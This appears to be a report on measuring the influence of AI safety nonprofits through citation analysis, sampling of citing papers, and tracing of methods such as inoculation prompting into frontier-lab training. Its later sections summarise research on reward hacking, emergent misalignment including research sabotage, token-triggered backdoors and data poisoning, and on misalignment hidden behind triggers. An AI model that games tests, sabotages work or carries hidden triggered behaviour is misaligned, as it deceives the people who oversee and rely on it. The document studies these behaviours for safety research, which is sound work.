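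Using a narrower field solves that problem but can leave too few papers to compare with. The conference study described earlier found only nine control papers at three large conferences in more than seven years, so any one of them could change the average substantially. For subjects with so few papers, it seems best to compare with all safety papers from the same year and say so, or to give the result for both a narrow and a broad group.

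### Medians and percentiles

Averages are a poor summary of citations because a few papers receive most of them. In ETO's latest tables, which cover 2019 to 2024, American authors contributed to 11,829 safety articles, with an average of 48.1 citations each. Of these, 1,643 were among the most-cited tenth of all safety articles and averaged 235.3 citations, so 14 per cent of the American articles had about 68 per cent of the citations.

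One highly cited paper can greatly raise a small organisation's average. Suppose a nonprofit's five papers have field-normalised scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 and 18. Their average is 4.0, which suggests an outstanding group, yet four of the five papers are below the field average of 1. The median, 0.5, describes the typical paper but doesn't reflect the highly cited one.

An assessor should report the median and the share of papers that reach a high percentile for their field and year, such as the top 10 per cent. Here that share would be one in five, assuming only the paper scoring 18 qualifies. Listing every paper is also worthwhile when there are so few. This group may suit a funder who wants an occasional breakthrough better than one who wants dependable work.

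### Lab papers among the most cited

A study posted on LessWrong in 2026 used a percentile measure to compare safety papers by frontier labs with those by everyone else. It collected 521 papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025 listed in three editions of the annual shallow review of AI safety. It found citation counts for 409 of them, as of 18 August 2026. It called a paper "highly cited" if it was in the top quarter by age-adjusted citations, with a cutoff of 45.8 citations a year.

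Of the 465 contributions with known affiliations, 169 (36.3 per cent) had at least one author from a frontier lab. Of those 169, 51 (about 30 per cent) were highly cited, compared with 47 (about 16 per cent) of the other 296. Lab contributions therefore made up 52.0 per cent of the 98 highly cited ones.

The gap is less certain than it looks because 112 contributions have no citation count. They could not qualify as highly cited, but those with known affiliations are still in the totals of 169 and 296. If the 112 were spread evenly, excluding them would raise both rates, and the labs' rate would still be almost twice that of the others. If all 112 came from outside the labs, excluding them would leave the labs at 30 per cent and the others at 26 per cent. The actual split is probably much less extreme, since labs also publish blog posts that indexes miss.

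More than half of the contributions that the study analysed in detail came from 2025. They were about eight to 20 months old when the citations were counted, and annual citation rates are unreliable for papers that young.

The figure of 16 per cent for "the rest" also covers universities, which may do better or worse than nonprofits, so it doesn't give the nonprofits' own rate. If 90 of the 296 contributions came from nonprofits, for example, a combined rate of 16 per cent could mean that 23 of the 90 were highly cited, making the rate 26 per cent for nonprofits and 12 per cent for everyone else. It could also mean that only six were, making the rate 7 per cent for nonprofits and 20 per cent for everyone else.

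The comparison counted any paper with at least one lab author as a lab paper, including many that nonprofits helped to write. Wichers and colleagues' paper on inoculation prompting would count as a lab paper even though seven of its 11 authors were listed under MATS, Constellation or Redwood. This rule could raise the labs' rate considerably if joint papers are cited more. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) describes earlier research that found the greatest impact in collaborations between universities and industry.

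The labs' papers also differed in content. The study's main question was how much safety research depends on more capable models. A language model rated stronger models as substantially helpful, but not essential, in 46.6 per cent of lab contributions and 28.2 per cent of the others. Contributions with this rating made up 32.9 per cent of the total but 47.9 per cent of the highly cited ones, so some of the labs' advantage may come from access to models or from the subjects they choose. The ratings are rough. When the study's author checked ten papers, the language model's score matched the author's on only five, although it was never off by more than one point on a four-point scale.

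To get a figure for nonprofits, someone would need to reclassify the 521 contributions by lead organisation, with joint papers in a separate group, and then compare papers from the same year and subfield. The dataset is small enough for two people to do this by hand.

### Companies and universities

Strauss and colleagues compared companies with universities. They collected papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and gave each organisation fractional credit.

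| Organisation | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Meta | 64 | 12,584 | 196 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 11,973 | 32 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |
| **All five companies** | 1,527 | 119,845 | 78 |
| Stanford | 828 | 19,701 | 24 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 878 | 17,030 | 19 |
| University of Washington | 433 | 13,010 | 30 |
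| MIT | 607 | 12,276 | 20 |
| UC Berkeley | 421 | 9,705 | 23 |
| New York University | 411 | 7,136 | 17 |
| **All six universities** | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |

The companies wrote fewer than half as many papers as the universities but had about 50 per cent more citations. Among the 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations than any of the universities. Even after allowing for subject matter, the researchers estimated that a company paper had up to about a 9 per cent chance of being among the most-cited 1 per cent, compared with around 1 or 2 per cent or lower for a university paper.

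"Citations per paper" draws on different sources in different rows. The researchers added research from the companies' websites to what they found in OpenAlex for OpenAI and Anthropic. They did not do this for Meta, and they acknowledge that the omission probably understates the companies' impact. The table also gives raw totals, so an organisation whose best work came early has an advantage.

ETO's tables show a much less regular pattern. Microsoft's safety articles average 99.7 citations and Meta's 70.5, compared with 90.3 for Carnegie Mellon's and 71.1 for Stanford's. ETO credits an article to every institution with an affiliated author, defines safety broadly, and includes older work. With those choices, the clear divide between companies and universities disappears. The result for the frontier labs may well be sound, but it doesn't establish that companies in general are cited more.

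Nonprofits are missing from both comparisons. Strauss and colleagues had no category for them, and when a nonprofit researcher co-wrote a paper with someone at one of the 11 organisations, the nonprofit's share of the citations was not credited to any organisation. ETO ranks organisations by output and has a separate table for companies but none for nonprofits. The tenth organisation in its overall ranking has 326 articles, more than any alignment nonprofit is likely to have published.

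### Why an organisation's totals keep rising

Nonprofits do publish figures about themselves, usually as running totals. MATS has updated its own several times in just over a year:

| Announcement | Papers | Citations | h-index | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS 9.0 applications, autumn 2025 | 115+ | 5,200+ | 32 | 45 |
| MATS summer 2026 applications, due in January | 150+ | 7,400+ | 37 | 49 |
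| MATS autumn 2026 applications, due in June | 200+ | 12,300+ | not given | 62 |
| MATS website, November 2026 | 215+ | 17,000+ | 59 | 79 |

The last column is calculated from the rounded figures. The totals include any paper that a fellow co-wrote. MATS has linked its citation count to a Google Scholar profile, so the count probably comes from Google Scholar, the index with the widest coverage.

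Citations more than tripled while the number of papers less than doubled. Most of the increase in citations could come from old papers, so it may not reflect a rapid improvement in quality. Between the last two rows, MATS added about 15 papers and 4,700 citations. If the new papers had earned all of those citations, they would have averaged more than 300 each within months of publication, so papers that were already out almost certainly earned most of them.

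A cumulative count rarely falls, because papers keep their old citations. The number of papers that could cite them is also growing. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that research on large language models grew by 886 per cent between 2019 and 2024. An equally good paper is therefore likely to receive more citations now than it would have a few years ago.

An organisation's h-index can also keep rising after it stops doing research. The h-index is the largest number *h* such that *h* of the organisation's papers have at least *h* citations each. MATS's h-index of 59 means that 59 of its papers have at least 59 citations each. If an organisation published 20 papers on the same day and then closed, and each paper gained five citations a year, its h-index would rise from 5 after one year to 20 after four. Its total citations would rise from 100 to 400 over the same period.

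Splitting the total by cohort avoids mixing old and new work, but makes recent work look worse than it is. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* gives average citations for fellows in nine cohorts. The four oldest cohorts average between 33.0 and 45.9, while the three newest average 0.9, 8.3 and 2.2. When the analysis was done, fellows in cohort 6.0 had had about two years to publish, and those in cohort 9.0 only about six months. Dividing by time doesn't fully solve this, because a project takes months to become a paper, and only 12 of the 87 fellows in cohort 9.0 had published anything.

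To find out whether an organisation's newer papers are doing better than its older ones, an assessor should compare their citations over the same length of time. The assessor can count the citations each paper received in its first 12 months and divide by the average for safety papers published in the same year, over the same 12 months. If the median score rises from one publication year to the next, the organisation's typical paper is attracting more attention relative to its field.

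## Why citation counts can overstate or understate influence

Two papers with 50 citations each can differ greatly in influence. One may have supplied the method for 20 new experiments, while the other appears only in the opening paragraphs of 50 papers. A citation's role in the citing paper, which researchers call its *citation function*, may be background, comparison, use of a method or criticism. A count adds all of these together, so it can overstate the influence of a paper cited mostly as background. It can also understate influence, because it misses any that never reaches an indexed reference list.

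### How often a citation means use

*Identifying Meaningful Citations* (Valenzuela, Ha and Etzioni, 2015) examined 465 citations among 20,527 computational linguistics papers. An expert labelled each citation as related work, comparison, use or extension. For one much-cited algorithm, a sentence that listed it among several successful methods counted as related work, while "we follow the definition" counted as use. Only 14.6 per cent of the citations were uses or extensions. Two experts who labelled a subset agreed on 83.6 per cent of citations with the four labels, and on 93.9 per cent when they only had to separate uses and extensions from related work and comparisons.

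In *How status of research papers affects the way they are read*, Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2022) asked researchers how much the papers they cited had influenced them, since readers can judge only what the text reveals. They emailed about 63,000 researchers who had published papers in 2015, and 9,380 of them rated 17,154 references on a five-point scale. Excluding self-citations, respondents rated 53.6 per cent of the references as having at most a minor influence, such as adding a sentence to the discussion. They said another 17.6 per cent had shaped a core part of the paper or motivated the whole project. The 15 fields surveyed included electrical engineering and telecommunications but not computer science, so the shares in machine learning may differ.

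Both studies found that roughly one in six citations was important, but they measured different things. An author can use a dataset without changing their research plans, and a paper that redirects someone's project can get only a passing mention.

### What inflates a count

Citation counts include background mentions. Roytburg and Miller's study of co-authorship cites Redwood's paper on AI control in a short history of the field, to explain what the term means. Their analysis does not depend on Redwood's method, but Redwood's paper still gains a full citation. Such mentions are the most common kind of citation. *Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label the citations in 1,746 papers from three language-processing conferences. The model labelled 60 per cent as mere mentions, 21 per cent as supporting and 19 per cent as contrasting.

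A quick check is to see where and how often the citing paper mentions the work. In Valenzuela and colleagues' tests, the number of mentions in each section was the best single clue to whether a citation mattered. Comparing a citing paper's first preprint with its final version also helps, because a reference that appears only in the final version may be there to satisfy a reviewer. *Status drives how we cite* (2020), an earlier version of Teplitskiy and colleagues' study, reported that authors gave their lowest quality ratings to references they had found during peer review.

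**Standard benchmarks.** Authors often cite a benchmark only because it is well known. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) cites the papers behind ImageNet, GLUE and SuperGLUE as examples of shared benchmarks without running any of them. The assessor can check whether a citing paper used the benchmark by looking for a score in its results. Even if it reports one, its authors may have used the benchmark without accepting the nonprofit's argument about what it measures.

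A study's citation count rises even when the citing author doubts its conclusions. For example, Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a paper that compares research on "scheming", in which AI systems covertly pursue goals of their own, with the failures of ape-language research 50 years ago. These critics of scheming research warn that a small set of overlapping authors may be over-interpreting what models do, and any study they cite to make that case gains a citation. Criticism shows that someone noticed the work, and it can lead to better experiments, but it should have its own label. Liu and colleagues' figure of 19 per cent overestimates critical citations, because their "contrasting" label also covers competing methods that a paper tries to improve on.

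**Famous co-authors.** The MIT economist Pierre Azoulay and two colleagues tested how status affects citations in the life sciences by looking at what happened after scientists won a prestigious appointment at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, according to MIT News' *How the ‘Matthew Effect’ helps some scientific papers gain popularity*. The Hospitalist's *Researcher status affects paper popularity, study suggests* reports that citations rose 12 per cent above the expected level and that the effect was much larger for papers published shortly before the award. Those papers were already out, so the award could not have improved them.

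In *A Probe into Causes of Non-citation Based on Survey Data* (2015), 46 per cent of about 200 researchers surveyed said they cited authors for their popularity, and 26 per cent said they cited people to stay on good terms with them.

A well-known co-author from a frontier lab might raise a nonprofit paper's citations in the same way. Comparing the nonprofit's joint papers with its other papers would not show whether this happens, since lab researchers may choose to join the stronger projects. It would be better to copy Azoulay's design by taking papers published before one of their authors joined a lab and comparing their citations after the move with those of similar papers.

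Citations of famous papers can still reflect real influence. Teplitskiy and colleagues estimated that a reference with a single citation had a 6.2 per cent chance of having had a major influence on the citing author, compared with 15.6 per cent for a reference with 1,000 citations and 20.6 per cent for one with 10,000. Part of the reason may be that people read famous work more carefully. When the survey showed respondents how often others had cited a reference, they rated less-cited papers lower. *Do "bad" citations have "good" effects?* (2023) describes a loop in which researchers use citation counts to decide what to read, which draws more attention to papers that are already widely cited. Fame can therefore bring a paper real influence, whether or not the paper deserves it. A citation of a small nonprofit's paper may overstate influence more than a citation of a famous one.

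Citation counts may favour famous work even more as researchers let language models choose their references. Liu and colleagues removed citations from papers and asked six models to fill the gaps. The models chose works with up to 4.5 times as many citations as the ones people had chosen, and the gap was widest for supporting citations. A smaller share of the models' citations were contrasting, at 11 to 17 per cent. Newer models may behave differently, but a preference for highly cited work would put recent papers from obscure nonprofits at a disadvantage.

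### Citation within a small circle

A paper can gather many citations from people who already know its authors. Some of this is normal. In Liu and colleagues' sample, human authors gave 7 to 10 per cent of their citations to themselves or direct collaborators. That range is a rough baseline because the researchers considered only first and last authors and could trace co-author chains for only about a quarter of the citations.

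There is more evidence about who works with whom in alignment research than about who cites whom. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 per cent of co-authorship ties stayed within AI safety or within AI ethics. Such ties often reflect shared employers and training, and are weak evidence of what people read. The two fields are also less separate than they appear from this figure, because 51 per cent of the authors in the network had work that matched both safety and ethics keywords. Chains of up to five co-authorships connected 16.9 per cent of the possible pairs of safety and ethics researchers, compared with 21.5 per cent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random.

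Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, came closer to measuring intellectual contact. They had a language model score 1,780 safety papers and 1,775 ethics papers on how far each engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' concerns. They classed 95.4 per cent as disengaged, while 59 papers both addressed the fields' disagreements and tried to develop a joint approach. But a paper on a model's internal circuits may have no reason to discuss hiring discrimination, so a high rate of disengagement does not in itself show neglect.

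The evidence that company-funded research is insular is weaker than its reputation suggests. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* analysed about 49,800 AI papers and described industry-funded work as increasingly insular, but it found that industry-funded papers cited one another only about two percentage points more than the average across funding types. The tendency to cite papers from the same group was stronger among papers with other funding and among those with none.

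None of these studies measured how often alignment nonprofits cite one another. An assessor can do so for a particular set of papers by adapting a ratio from the study of company funding:

concentration = (share of citing papers that come from the circle) / (circle's share of all papers in the field)

In the conference study described earlier, 16 per cent of the 2026 safety papers had a visible link to the tracked safety organisations, programmes and funders. If 48 per cent of the papers citing a nonprofit's work that year had such a link, the concentration would be 3, meaning linked papers cited the work three times as often as their share of the safety papers would predict.

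People disagree about how worrying a high figure is. Transformer argues that safety researchers share donors, offices and friends to an unhealthy degree, so their ideas escape scrutiny and their work clusters around a few topics. Transformer is itself fairly close to the field, as its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds much of the field's work. Some language-processing researchers complain that newcomers to interpretability "reinvent" existing methods because they pay too little attention to academic venues. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, reported that safety researchers often gave this reason for avoiding those venues: "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

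The field's defence is that a young specialism has few other people to cite it. Transformer acknowledges that safety researchers worked almost alone for close to a decade, and that experts in any subject form silos. Speed matters too, since even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh add that separate communities can pursue independent lines of inquiry that a forced merger would dilute.

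The defence is stronger for control than for interpretability. Few control papers have appeared at the large conferences, so early work on control could hardly have drawn most of its citations from outsiders. Interpretability is a much bigger subject with an older, related academic literature, so citations that come mostly from insiders are harder to excuse there. The assessor can check whether citations become less concentrated as a paper ages and the subject grows, and whether the citing papers omit earlier academic work on the same technique.

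Citation within a closed group is a bigger problem if nobody outside the group tests the results. In a pilot study, Navaie read ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its central claim. With so few papers, the true share that cite one could be as high as 27.8 per cent, and only one person did the coding. Still, the result suggests that many citations in this field seldom mean that others have repeatedly confirmed a finding.

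### What a count leaves out

Citation counts can understate the influence of forum posts. Redwood published causal scrubbing, a method for testing explanations of how a model works, as an Alignment Forum post. One reader, rusheb, replied by describing a kind of hypothesis the method can't test and suggesting an extension. This is closer engagement than most citations involve, but citation indexes don't normally record it. Even when a paper formally cites a post, the writer may get no credit. Roytburg and Miller, for example, cite a post on "outer" and "inner" misalignment but give its author as "Alignment Forum". Searching the full text of papers for a post's title and web address will find references of this kind.

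Labs and governments usually publish system cards and policy papers on their own websites, where citation indexes may miss the references. If a lab's system card credits METR for an evaluation, for example, METR's citation count may not change. The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* is easier to trace because it is also on arXiv. The assessor should download such documents, search them for the names of the organisation, its authors and its methods, and report the results separately from academic citations.

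Citation counts can understate influence when an idea becomes so familiar that people stop citing its source. The sociologist Robert Merton named this "obliteration by incorporation" in 1968. In *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023) looked for physics papers that used a discovery's characteristic phrase without citing the work behind it. They estimated that foundational papers had, on average, 0.98 of these hidden citations for every ordinary one. For the 1981 paper that introduced cosmological inflation, the estimate was 8.8 hidden citations for every ordinary one. The estimates for individual papers are provisional because the method worked at the level of topics.

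The same check works for a nonprofit's idea if its name is distinctive. "Causal scrubbing" is a good search term, but "control" has too many other meanings. If 120 papers use the phrase and 80 of them cite Redwood's work, the other 40 are hidden citations. The assessor should also check what those 40 papers cite instead. In the physics topics examined, around 60 per cent of hidden citations came with a reference to another paper that cited the original, so reviews and later applications received much of the credit.

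Searching for the name that other researchers use is important. For 78.8 per cent of the foundational papers, the characteristic phrase did not appear in the title or abstract, which suggests that someone else usually coined it. These papers were also unusually well cited, averaging 434 ordinary citations, so hidden citations probably matter much less for a typical nonprofit paper from the past two years.

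Citation counts miss the influence of research on people who use it without publishing a paper. Valenzuela and colleagues built their classifier into a search engine for scientific papers. People who use the engine benefit from the research, but most have no reason to cite it. The same is true of engineers who adopt a safety method inside a lab and never publish the work. To find this kind of use, the assessor has to ask likely users or look for traces in software and product documents.

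A low early citation count is weak evidence that a paper failed, because citations take time to accumulate. In the study of company funding, papers at the ten AI conferences most often cited work from two years earlier. If that pattern holds, citations to Wichers and colleagues' 2025 paper on inoculation prompting will peak in 2027. An assessor should list papers less than three years old separately and count their citations again later.

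### Reading 100 citing papers

An assessor can correct for several of these problems by reading a random sample of the citing papers. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 papers cite a nonprofit's research after the assessor removes duplicates and self-citations. The assessor draws 100 of them at random, and two readers label each one independently.

The readers use Valenzuela and colleagues' four labels and add a fifth for criticism. If a paper cites the research several times, they record only the strongest label. From strongest to weakest, the labels are extension, use, criticism, comparison and background. The readers also record whether the citing authors belong to alignment nonprofits and fellowships, frontier labs or neither. They should decide in advance how to classify joint papers, for example by lead organisation.

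The main result is how many papers used the research, which includes extending it. Before they discuss any disagreements, the readers' answers look like this:

| | Second reader: used | Second reader: not used |
|---|---|---|
| First reader: used | 15 | 4 |
| First reader: not used | 3 | 78 |

They agree on 93 of the 100 papers, but this sounds better than it is. Most citations are not uses, so two careless readers who mostly answered "not used" would also agree often. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

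κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The first reader marked 19 papers as used and the second marked 18, so *p*ₑ = 0.19 × 0.18 + 0.81 × 0.82 = 0.70. Kappa is (0.93 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70), or about 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. For comparison, Navaie reported a kappa of 0.79 when applying a scoring rubric to eight alignment papers. If kappa were much lower, the readers should rewrite their definitions and label a fresh sample.

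The readers then discuss the seven disputed papers and decide that three of them did use the research, which brings the total to 18. For a share *p* in a sample of *n* papers, the Wilson 95 per cent confidence interval is:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

With *p* = 0.18 and *n* = 100, the interval runs from 11.7 to 26.7 per cent. So about 180 of the 1,000 citing papers probably used the research, with a plausible range of 117 to 267. The Wilson formula is a good choice because it gives a sensible range even when the count is very low. Navaie used it for the result of zero out of ten.

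The final labels also show who the users were:

| Function | Nonprofits and fellowships | Frontier labs | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 22 | 6 | 33 | 61 |
| Comparison | 5 | 2 | 8 | 15 |
| Criticism | 1 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Use | 8 | 2 | 4 | 14 |
| Extension | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| **Total** | 39 | 10 | 51 | 100 |

Citation counts alone can overstate academic influence. More than half of the citing papers came from outside the nonprofits and labs, but only five of those 51 papers used the research, compared with 11 of the 39 from nonprofits and fellowships. The intervals for these proportions are wide, at 4 to 21 per cent for the outside papers and 17 to 44 per cent for those from nonprofits and fellowships. Sampling 100 papers from each group would give a firmer comparison. The two uses by frontier labs are too few to support a percentage, but each is worth following up.

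Readers can agree with each other and still be wrong. The assessor can test their labels by emailing some of the citing authors and asking, as Teplitskiy and colleagues did, how much the reference influenced the research choices in their paper. It is best to include authors from the "background" group, since readers are most likely to miss influence there.

Labelling the other 900 papers by hand would take a long time, and language models can do only part of the job reliably. *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?* (Bezerra and Amancio, 2026) tested eight fairly small open models on two standard datasets. It measured accuracy with macro-F1, which weights every category equally and has a maximum of 1. The best prompts scored 0.62 with six categories and 0.76 with three, while older, specialised models trained on labelled examples scored 0.70 and 0.85. The six-category test had only 92 examples.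 According to Bezerra and Amancio, *Can LLMs Predict Citation Intent?* (2025) found similar scores for prompting, and higher scores when the same model was trained on labelled examples. Today's leading models may do better, but an assessor should confirm that on the 100 hand-labelled papers before trusting one.

All eight models did worse when Bezerra and Amancio withheld the sentence containing the citation, so titles and abstracts are not enough. On the three-category dataset, they tried defining each label in the prompt for two models, and it helped both. Models that reasoned at length before answering were no more accurate and took at least 22 times as long.

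Even a good classifier can distort the total. Valenzuela and colleagues' system found 90 per cent of the important citations, but only 65 per cent of those it flagged were important. At those rates, if 180 of the 1,000 citing papers had used the nonprofit's research, the system would flag about 249 papers, but only 162 of those would have used it. Reporting all 249 would overstate the total by more than a third. The assessor can instead have two people read the flagged papers. This is about a quarter of the work of reading all 1,000, though it would miss about 18 papers that used the research but were not flagged.

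## Tracing research methods into frontier labs

A citation in a frontier lab's paper doesn't show whether the lab has adopted the cited work. To find out, the assessor has to read other documents, especially system cards, and ask people who work at the lab.

### A scale of evidence

It helps to grade the evidence by how far the lab has come to rely on the work.

| Step | What the lab has done | Where the evidence appears | How far to trust it |
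|---|---|---|---|
| Citation | Named the work | Reference lists and footnotes | Shows awareness only |
| Replication | Repeated or extended the experiment | Lab papers and research blogs | Strong if the data and code are public |
| In-house test | Tried the method on its own models or training tasks | Lab papers, system cards, staff posts | Fairly good, though labs may leave out failures |
| Adoption | Used the method in training, testing or release decisions | System cards, risk reports, interviews | Usually rests on the lab's word |
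| Continued use | Kept using it for later models | Successive system cards, interviews | Good only if the lab names the models |

A method does not have to pass through every step. A lab can adopt a method without publishing a replication, or replicate a result and never use it.

Experiments on a frontier lab's model are easy to mistake for in-house tests, because outsiders can train some commercial models through a company's public fine-tuning service. Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 this way for their paper on inoculation prompting, but OpenAI did not run the experiments.

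Co-authorship and acknowledgements show that a lab's staff had contact with the research, but not that the lab used it. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) appeared on Anthropic's research blog in October 2026. Four of the seven authors were at MATS and one each at Stanford, FAR.AI and Anthropic. Their method confines what a model learns from detected cheating to a set of parameters that the developer deletes after training. They tested it only on small models with simple monitors, so the post is not evidence that Anthropic trains Claude this way.

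System cards are the best public evidence of adoption, because a company describes in them what it did to a named model. But they are the company's own account and can contain mistakes. Anthropic first reported in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 that it had trained on only the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning test. It later corrected this to a reshuffled mix of the public training and test sets. An assessor should save a dated copy of a card and read its list of changes.

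A lab's successive reports can show whether it keeps using a method. Anthropic publishes a system card with each model and a risk report every three to six months, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). If a method stops appearing in these documents, the lab may have dropped it or stopped mentioning it.

Staff can supply what the documents leave out, such as when the lab first used a method and where the idea came from. One person may know only one team's work, so the assessor should ask for the model, the date and the stage of training, and look for a second person who can confirm these details.

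### Emergent misalignment and the labs' follow-up studies

One line of nonprofit research can be followed nearly all the way along this scale. It began with fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of a particular task. In February 2025, Betley and colleagues, including researchers from Truthful AI, reported that fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples could make a model behave badly in general. When they trained models to write code with security flaws, the models also became more likely to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code and to promote anti-human views. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

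In one of their comparisons, the training prompts asked for insecure code for educational purposes, and the broad misalignment did not appear, according to a LessWrong post on later work. Because the code was still insecure, the request seems to have changed what the model learned about itself.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a nonprofit that works on worst-case outcomes from advanced AI, collaborated on that paper. CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes two later contributions. One showed that emergent misalignment can also arise from examples of *reward hacking*, satisfying the letter of a task while evading its purpose, for instance by writing code that passes only the visible tests. The other showed that models can become misaligned even after training on harmless answers that express odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

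OpenAI and Anthropic both followed up on the emergent misalignment result. OpenAI's *Persona features control emergent misalignment* (2025) connected the effect to persona-like features inside the model. The paper counts as replication because it extended a published result.

Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025) studied models that learned to cheat in training environments the company uses in production. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks and a scoring program rewards the attempts that succeed. Anthropic found that the cheating could generalise to other misbehaviour, including sabotage of research. This counts as an in-house test of the nonprofits' finding, and it tested the danger to real products more closely than the original experiments did, because nobody had to write a dataset of deliberately bad answers.

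### How inoculation prompting works

In October 2025 two groups published a remedy, *inoculation prompting*, that resembles the educational prompts. The developer asks for the bad behaviour in the training prompts and leaves the request out when people use the model.

Training a model on code that passes one visible test but fails on everything else teaches it to cheat. Inoculation adds an instruction to each training prompt asking for code that works only on the test provided. The model can then match the examples by following the instruction, so training puts less pressure on it to cheat without being asked.

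Tan and colleagues, six of whose seven authors list CLR as an affiliation, began with harmless traits. They trained GPT-4.1 on school maths questions answered in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model then did both when it answered unrelated questions. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example, the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals.

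In another experiment, half of the answers were in Spanish and half in French. Without inoculation, the trained model answered in Spanish about 60 per cent of the time and in French about 40 per cent. Adding the Spanish instruction to only the Spanish half produced a model that reliably answered in French. In the capitals experiment, inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also weakened its learning of capitals. This did not happen with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

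The researchers then studied emergent misalignment using three datasets: insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes in art. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the broad misalignment in all three. The models still learned the narrow habit, so the one trained on insecure code still wrote insecure code. A placebo instruction worded much like an effective one, but without any mention of flawed code, did not help.

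Inoculation also worked against a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour. The researchers mixed 6,000 examples of insecure code, each marked with a trigger, with 6,000 examples of secure code. An instruction describing an assistant that turns evil in response to "an unusual token" protected the model without naming the trigger. A developer could therefore use such an instruction without knowing which examples an attacker had poisoned.

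Wichers and colleagues worked on the method at the same time, in a project led by Anthropic's fellowship. They fine-tuned small open models on four datasets that each paired a useful skill with a bad habit. They compared inoculation with a simpler approach that leaves training unchanged and adds a safety instruction afterwards.

| Training data | Model | Bad habit | Result with inoculation |
|---|---|---|---|
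| Coding problems | Qwen 2 7B | Writing code that passes only the visible test | All four prompts beat the simpler approach, and two gave more correct solutions than the model before training |
| Restaurant reviews | Llama 3 8B | Assuming that reviews mentioning ambiance are positive | The best prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy |
| Maths problems | Gemma 2B | Agreeing with a user who is wrong | Most prompts stating that the user was right reduced it |
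| Reddit replies | Qwen 2 7B | Harassing language | Four of five prompts beat the simpler approach |

The group also found a way to choose an instruction before training. Instructions that drew more of the bad behaviour from the original model tended to inoculate better. The correlation was 0.90 for the restaurant reviews, 0.69 for the Reddit replies and 0.57 for the maths problems, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. For coding, it was 0.57 with another model, Mixtral, but the method could not be used with Qwen because none of the instructions made the original model cheat.

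Small changes in wording could matter a lot. On the maths problems, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Anthropic's blog post on the paper lists further limits: the developer has to know which behaviour to guard against, longer training sometimes weakened the protection, and in some cases the trained model complied more readily with harmful requests.

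Later work suggests that the method is less selective than the early results indicated. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* (Riché and nielsrolf, 2026) showed that any fixed prompt used throughout training can tie what the model learns to that prompt, so good traits also appear less often once the prompt is removed. Varying the instruction's wording across examples largely avoided this. Riché was one of Tan's co-authors, so the correction came partly from the group that had proposed the method.

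Inoculation may also hide misalignment without removing it. Tan and colleagues found that a system prompt such as "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misalignment in an inoculated model. *Conditional misalignment* (2026), which cites both inoculation papers, reports that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind such triggers. A lab's use of a method is therefore poor evidence that the method works as well as its first papers suggested.

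### What Anthropic has disclosed about Claude

In the November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic says it trains Claude with inoculation prompting, which it describes as a simple change to reinforcement learning prompts that presents reward hacking as acceptable. The company says it has used the technique since it trained Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, on "a significant subset of our coding environments", including those where models are most likely to cheat. A footnote cites both Wichers and colleagues and Tan and colleagues.

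The card also reports that, while monitoring the model's internal features during training, staff noticed one feature responding very often to an inoculation prompt, which encouraged the model to do as well as it could on the objective grading criteria. This detail is incidental to that part of the card, which makes it more convincing than a general statement of policy. Together, the two passages show that Anthropic adopted inoculation prompting and continued to use it from the first Claude 4 models to Opus 4.5.

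Anthropic did not necessarily get the method from either paper. Its *System Card Addendum* for Claude Opus 4.1, the successor to Opus 4, is dated August 2025, so Anthropic must have trained Opus 4 before then. Both papers came out in October.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Betley and colleagues report emergent misalignment and the effect of educational prompts |
| Before August 2025 | Anthropic trains Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 with inoculation prompting |
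| October 2025 | The CLR-led and Anthropic-led papers appear |
| November 2025 | Anthropic describes its use of the method and cites both papers |

The order of events rules out the nonprofit's paper as the source of Anthropic's first use of the technique, though an assessor who saw only the system card could easily conclude otherwise. Anthropic's staff could have developed the idea from the educational prompts, heard it from researchers elsewhere before publication, or thought of it themselves. Anthropic does not say in the card which of these happened.

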